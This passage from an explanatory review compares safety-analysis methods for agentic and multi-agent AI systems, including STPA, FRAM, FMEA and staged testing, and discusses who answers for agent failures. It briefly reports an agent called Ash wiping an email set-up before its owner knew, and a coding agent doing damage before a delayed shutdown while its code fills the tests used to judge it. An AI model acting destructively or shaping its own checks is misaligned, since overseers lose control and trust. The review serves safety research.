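Official guidance mostly concerns what organisations should do in advance. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks deployers to limit what their agents can do, decide when a person must approve an action, and divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers. Users also have responsibilities, and deployers should give them the information and training they need to use agents responsibly. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), concentrates on security. It advises organisations to start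 with low-risk tasks, give agents as little access as possible and keep people in control of high-impact actions.

The two documents complement each other reasonably well, because dividing responsibilities does little good if an agent has access that nobody meant to give it. Both are advice rather than law, so neither determines who must compensate a victim.

### One named person for each agent

A simple rule would make one named person responsible for each agent. That person would then have a reason to check the agent's permissions before it starts and to stop it when it misbehaves, and a victim would know whom to contact. Shapira and colleagues cite proposals for identifiers that would link every agent to a person. They also observe that people already tend to hold the owner responsible.

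The main objection is that some failures can't be attributed to a single agent. After the online shop's double refund, for example, the people responsible for the two agents could each show that their agent followed its instructions. Nobody would be responsible for what happened between the agents, as with the broken signal at the steel plant.

A second rule, that somebody must also answer for how the agents work together, can deal with much of this objection. Naming a separate person for each pair of agents would be impractical, since five agents form ten pairs, but one person can answer for the whole system. That person would decide which agent may issue refunds and require both agents to use the same payment record. The people named for individual agents would still be useful because they know what each agent can do.

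Whether such a person exists depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Who can set rules for all the agents | Who could answer for failures between them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent. | That organisation | A manager whom it names |
| Several organisations share a platform with agreed rules. | The organisations jointly | Whoever their agreement names |
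| Agents meet on the open internet. | Nobody | Possibly nobody |

The last column is inferred from Reid and colleagues' categories. In the first situation, a company has little excuse for not making someone responsible. In the second, the agreement has to name someone in advance, since each organisation will have a reason to blame the others after a loss. On the open internet, an organisation can control its own agent's permissions and keep records, but they warn that some failures are beyond any single organisation's control. A victim may then have a claim against several companies or none, depending on the law.

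Naming a responsible person also does little to prevent an accident if that person lacks the power to act, though it gives the organisation someone to blame. Ash had a named owner throughout the experiment, but the owner learned that the email set-up was gone only after Ash had wiped it. The person who answers for an agent needs the same things as any other controller, including a way to stop the agent and feedback that does not come only from the agent.

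## What other methods of analysis find in the same systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes an example inside an AI company in which a safety team correctly shuts down a coding agent, but only after the agent has done damage. The researchers analysed the example with STPA and two other methods, which allows a rare side-by-side comparison.

The table compares those three methods with others that analysts can use on the same systems.

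| Method | What the analyst starts with | What it produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | A diagram of commands and feedback | Unsafe commands, their causes and safety constraints | How likely each one is, and anything the diagram omits |
| STECA | Documents about how an organisation intends to control a system | Duties and feedback that the documents omit | Whether people do what the documents say |
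| FRAM | A map of everyday activities and how they depend on each other | Ways that ordinary variation can add up to harm | Deliberate attempts to defeat the controls |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A list of parts | Ways each part can fail, ranked by risk | Harm from parts that all work as specified |
| Bayesian network | Test results for each agent, and the rule that combines their outputs | A range for the system's failure probability | Failures that the network omits |
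| Static analysis | The program that connects the agents | Known kinds of bug, before anything runs | Bugs for which nobody has written a rule |
| Simulation and staged testing | Working agents | How often they fail under test conditions | Rare failures and untested conditions |

### Three methods on one coding agent

In the scenario, developers use an AI agent to change their company's own code. Software monitors the agent's sessions, and people review its changes before merging them. The scenario draws on public documents, so it does not describe any particular company. It contains only one AI agent, and the other controllers are people.

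STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method for finding gaps in the plan for controlling a system. AI companies do not publish such a plan, so researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, other company reports and laws. They found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, nobody in particular had the duty to report incidents or the authority to pause the AI. One named controller could expand the AI's deployment, but none could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these duties and powers without publishing them.

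The STPA diagram had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe control action was the team shutting down the agent only after it had produced something harmful. This can happen because the company's decision procedure is slow or the warning is stuck in a queue. In both cases the team gives the right command and no component has failed.

The other two methods, STECA and FRAM, also pointed to delays, but only STPA connected the delay to a particular command and its possible causes. STECA identified the 30-minute monitoring delay as a possible problem, because an agent that made two changes a minute would make 60 before the warning arrived. FRAM showed that the monitor's assessment might arrive after a reviewer had merged the code.

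FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) asks what happens when several activities vary at once, each within its acceptable range. The researchers mapped six activities, such as reviewing code and setting policies, and found four ways that safeguards could weaken:

- Pressure to work faster loosens permissions, monitoring and review at the same time.
- A new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
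- The agent's code fills the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code, and check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

An STPA analyst could miss the gradual changes among these, because each command may be safe when it is given. However, FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, and these researchers had only documents. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents, so they had to set that assumption aside.

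The researchers recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. They ran the three in parallel, so they have not tested that order. They also say that other analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

### Putting a probability on the system

In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate how often a system will fail, which none of those three methods does. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, to find out whether three agents that vote are more reliable than one.

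Tunctürk and colleagues tested agents that read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. Each agent reads the same page separately, and the software keeps every statement that at least two agents report. The team submitted nine substances ten times each to three models and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right.

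They estimated a range for each agent's failure probability by combining its test results with many different starting assumptions about how reliable such an agent is. The range shows how much those assumptions matter, and it leaves out the chance variation that comes with a short test. The researchers then combined the estimates with the formula

system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*)*F*,

where *v* is the probability that the voting software itself fails and *F* is the probability that at least two agents fail. Counting any two failures is slightly pessimistic, since two agents that omit different statements can still produce a correct vote.

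For substances with several hazard statements, the upper estimates of the three agents' failure rates were 2.6%, 12.9% and 43.7%. If their failures are independent, *F* is 6.8%. Most of *F* comes from the two weaker agents failing together, which happens 5.6% of the time (0.129 × 0.437). With *v* at 0.1%, the system fails 6.9% of the time. The table gives the results for a mix in which 80% of substances have several statements.

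| Arrangement | Failures in the test | Estimated failure probability | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 69% to 99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 26% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 1% to 2% |
| Vote, calculated from the separate agents | | 3.6% to 6.2% | 53% to 70% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 60% to 89% |

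Voting was better than either weaker model alone but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Kohli's panel of nine judges was likewise barely more accurate than its best member.

In this example, the voting software affected the system's failure probability more than shared mistakes did. If the software failed 5% of the time, that probability would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone. If all of GPT-5-mini's failures came from a cause that also made the other two fail, the upper estimate would rise only from 6.2% to 7.2%.

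The network did not include the sequence of events that led to the one wrong vote. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so both remaining agents had to agree on each statement, and Qwen left one out. An STPA analyst could have found this by asking what the voting software does when an agent's answer is missing, though that is easier to see in hindsight. STPA would not have shown how often two weak agents outvote a strong one.

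The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because repeated runs on one substance are not independent. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%. It then overlapped with the range for GPT-5-mini, so the test could not show which arrangement was more reliable.

### Ranking failures by severity

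In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system and asks how each could fail and what would follow. The analyst scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. In the travel case, an analyst would easily list "the booking agent is offline". The wrong airport is harder to find this way because both agents met their requirements, although an experienced analyst might still think of it.

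Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA's severity ratings to decide which of a running system's warnings people should investigate. Their test system examined invoices, bank statements and other audit documents. It had two known defects, both in handoffs between stages. One stage identified each document's type but did not pass it on, so a later stage treated every document as an invoice. Another stage was meant to compare documents but received none.

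Over 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent the 243 rated critical to people and left the rest to automatic tracking, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43. However, 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the simulator, which had counted hidden files as missing documents.

More than 10,000 of the other findings came from treating every document as an invoice. Each was rated "marginal", so the rules sent none of them to a person. Yet this defect helped hide the errors that Boston and colleagues had planted in 100 of the runs, and the monitors could not tell those runs from clean ones. Rating findings one at a time can therefore hide a serious cause that they share. An STPA diagram could have shown both missing paths before the system ran. Boston and colleagues tested only the severity part of the ranking, because estimating probability and exposure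 requires data from real use.

### Checking the program and testing the agents

Software can also search for faults before the agents run. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes this kind of static analysis for bugs such as updates that overwrite each other and confirmations that come in the wrong order. A developer can repeat the check after every change, which would take a lot of work with a manual STPA. Because developers can add their own rules, they could also turn some STPA findings into automatic checks. In the online shop, one rule could be that no refund starts before the fraud check ends.

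Other problems appear only when the agents run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in four stages:

1. Simulations give the agents simplified tasks.
2. Sandbox tests add realistic conditions but keep the agents isolated.
3. A pilot uses the agents for real work on a small scale, with extra human oversight.
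4. Full deployment continues with monitoring.

If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the deployer should find out why before going further. Simulations run the real agents in an artificial environment, so they can reveal behavior that no diagram would show, such as the tendency to choose content farms that testers found in Anthropic's research system.

Simulations can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 61% chance that 500 runs will show no failure (0.999^500). Reid and colleagues therefore advise testers to cause problems deliberately, for example by withholding information or adding an agent that malfunctions. Testers can use STPA to choose which problems to cause. For example, the travel system's table of unsafe control actions includes a contractor who is not at head office, and simulating such a traveller would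 probably have revealed the wrong airport at once.

One suggested way to allow for the difference between a simulation and real use is to multiply the observed failure rate by a safety factor. A factor of 3 turns a 2% failure rate into 6%, but choosing the factor is a matter of judgment. Pilots can also mislead, because the extra human oversight may hide coordination problems that appear once that oversight is reduced. Even a change in a prompt's wording can alter how the agents behave together, so deployers have to repeat the tests when they change an agent.

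### Does STPA find more?

The best experimental evidence predates language-model agents. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students looked for safety requirements in software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

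| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest. It found about 23% of the requirements per hour, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees, so much of its lead over FMEA may have come from the extra time. The students rated the methods about equally easy to use.

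The shares are calculated out of the requirements that at least one of the three methods found, so they leave out any that all three missed. Trivial and vital requirements also count equally. Most of the students had little experience with safety analysis, and experts might get different results.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This evidence from industry is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so another method might have found the same defects.

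Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of STPA with other methods on systems of several language-model agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* states that it has not fully addressed such systems, and it does not compare STPA with alternatives. A useful experiment would be to have separate teams analyse the same new system with different methods before anyone runs it, then check which team's list of hazards best matches the failures that follow. This would also show how many listed hazards never cause trouble.

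### Objections to STPA for agents

STPA needs no failure rates, which is a practical advantage where companies replace their models every few months. A rate measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's, but a finding that the workflow lacks a feedback path still holds until someone adds one. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Leveson goes further and argues that the true probabilities of accidents are unknowable.

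Without probabilities, a deployer who has 50 safety constraints but can implement only ten gets little help in choosing among them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* deliberately does not rank its hazards, because that would require a company's own incident records. For a narrow task with known correct answers, such as reading hazard statements, even a wide probability range can help a deployer decide between designs. For open-ended work, it may be impossible to say what counts as a failure or to estimate how often one will happen.

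STPA also depends on the diagram, which may omit existing links, such as the shared files in the AI Village, or links that agents create later. Deployers can reduce this problem by comparing the diagram with logs of what each agent read and wrote, and redrawing it when the two differ.

Analysts may use language models to save time. For the coding-agent scenario, one copy of a model proposed loss scenarios and another grouped them. The researchers warn that this can skew which scenarios they consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a similar analysis tool. The controllers include the model, the software that checks its output, a voting system and an engineer. The hazards include an analysis guided by a false description of the system and a report released with known errors.

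An analysis is valid only within the boundaries the analyst draws, and Kroll and colleagues warn that a more detailed one is more likely to be mistaken for proof of safety. They still consider the approach promising for AI. Leveson and Thomas's claim that the four types of unsafe control action are complete could encourage the same mistake. The claim means only that any unsafe command will fit one of the types, so an analyst may still miss some of the commands or some of the contexts in which they are dangerous.

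Another objection is that the safeguards an analysis recommends can themselves cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that added controls make a system more complex. Leveson replies, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a control can help if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system, but that it is better to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. In the online shop, adding a third agent to approve or withhold payments would double the combinations of actions from 16 to 32. Removing one agent's permission to issue refunds would instead halve the original 16 to 8. It would also stop the two agents from both refunding the same item, although one could still send a replacement after the other had paid a refund.
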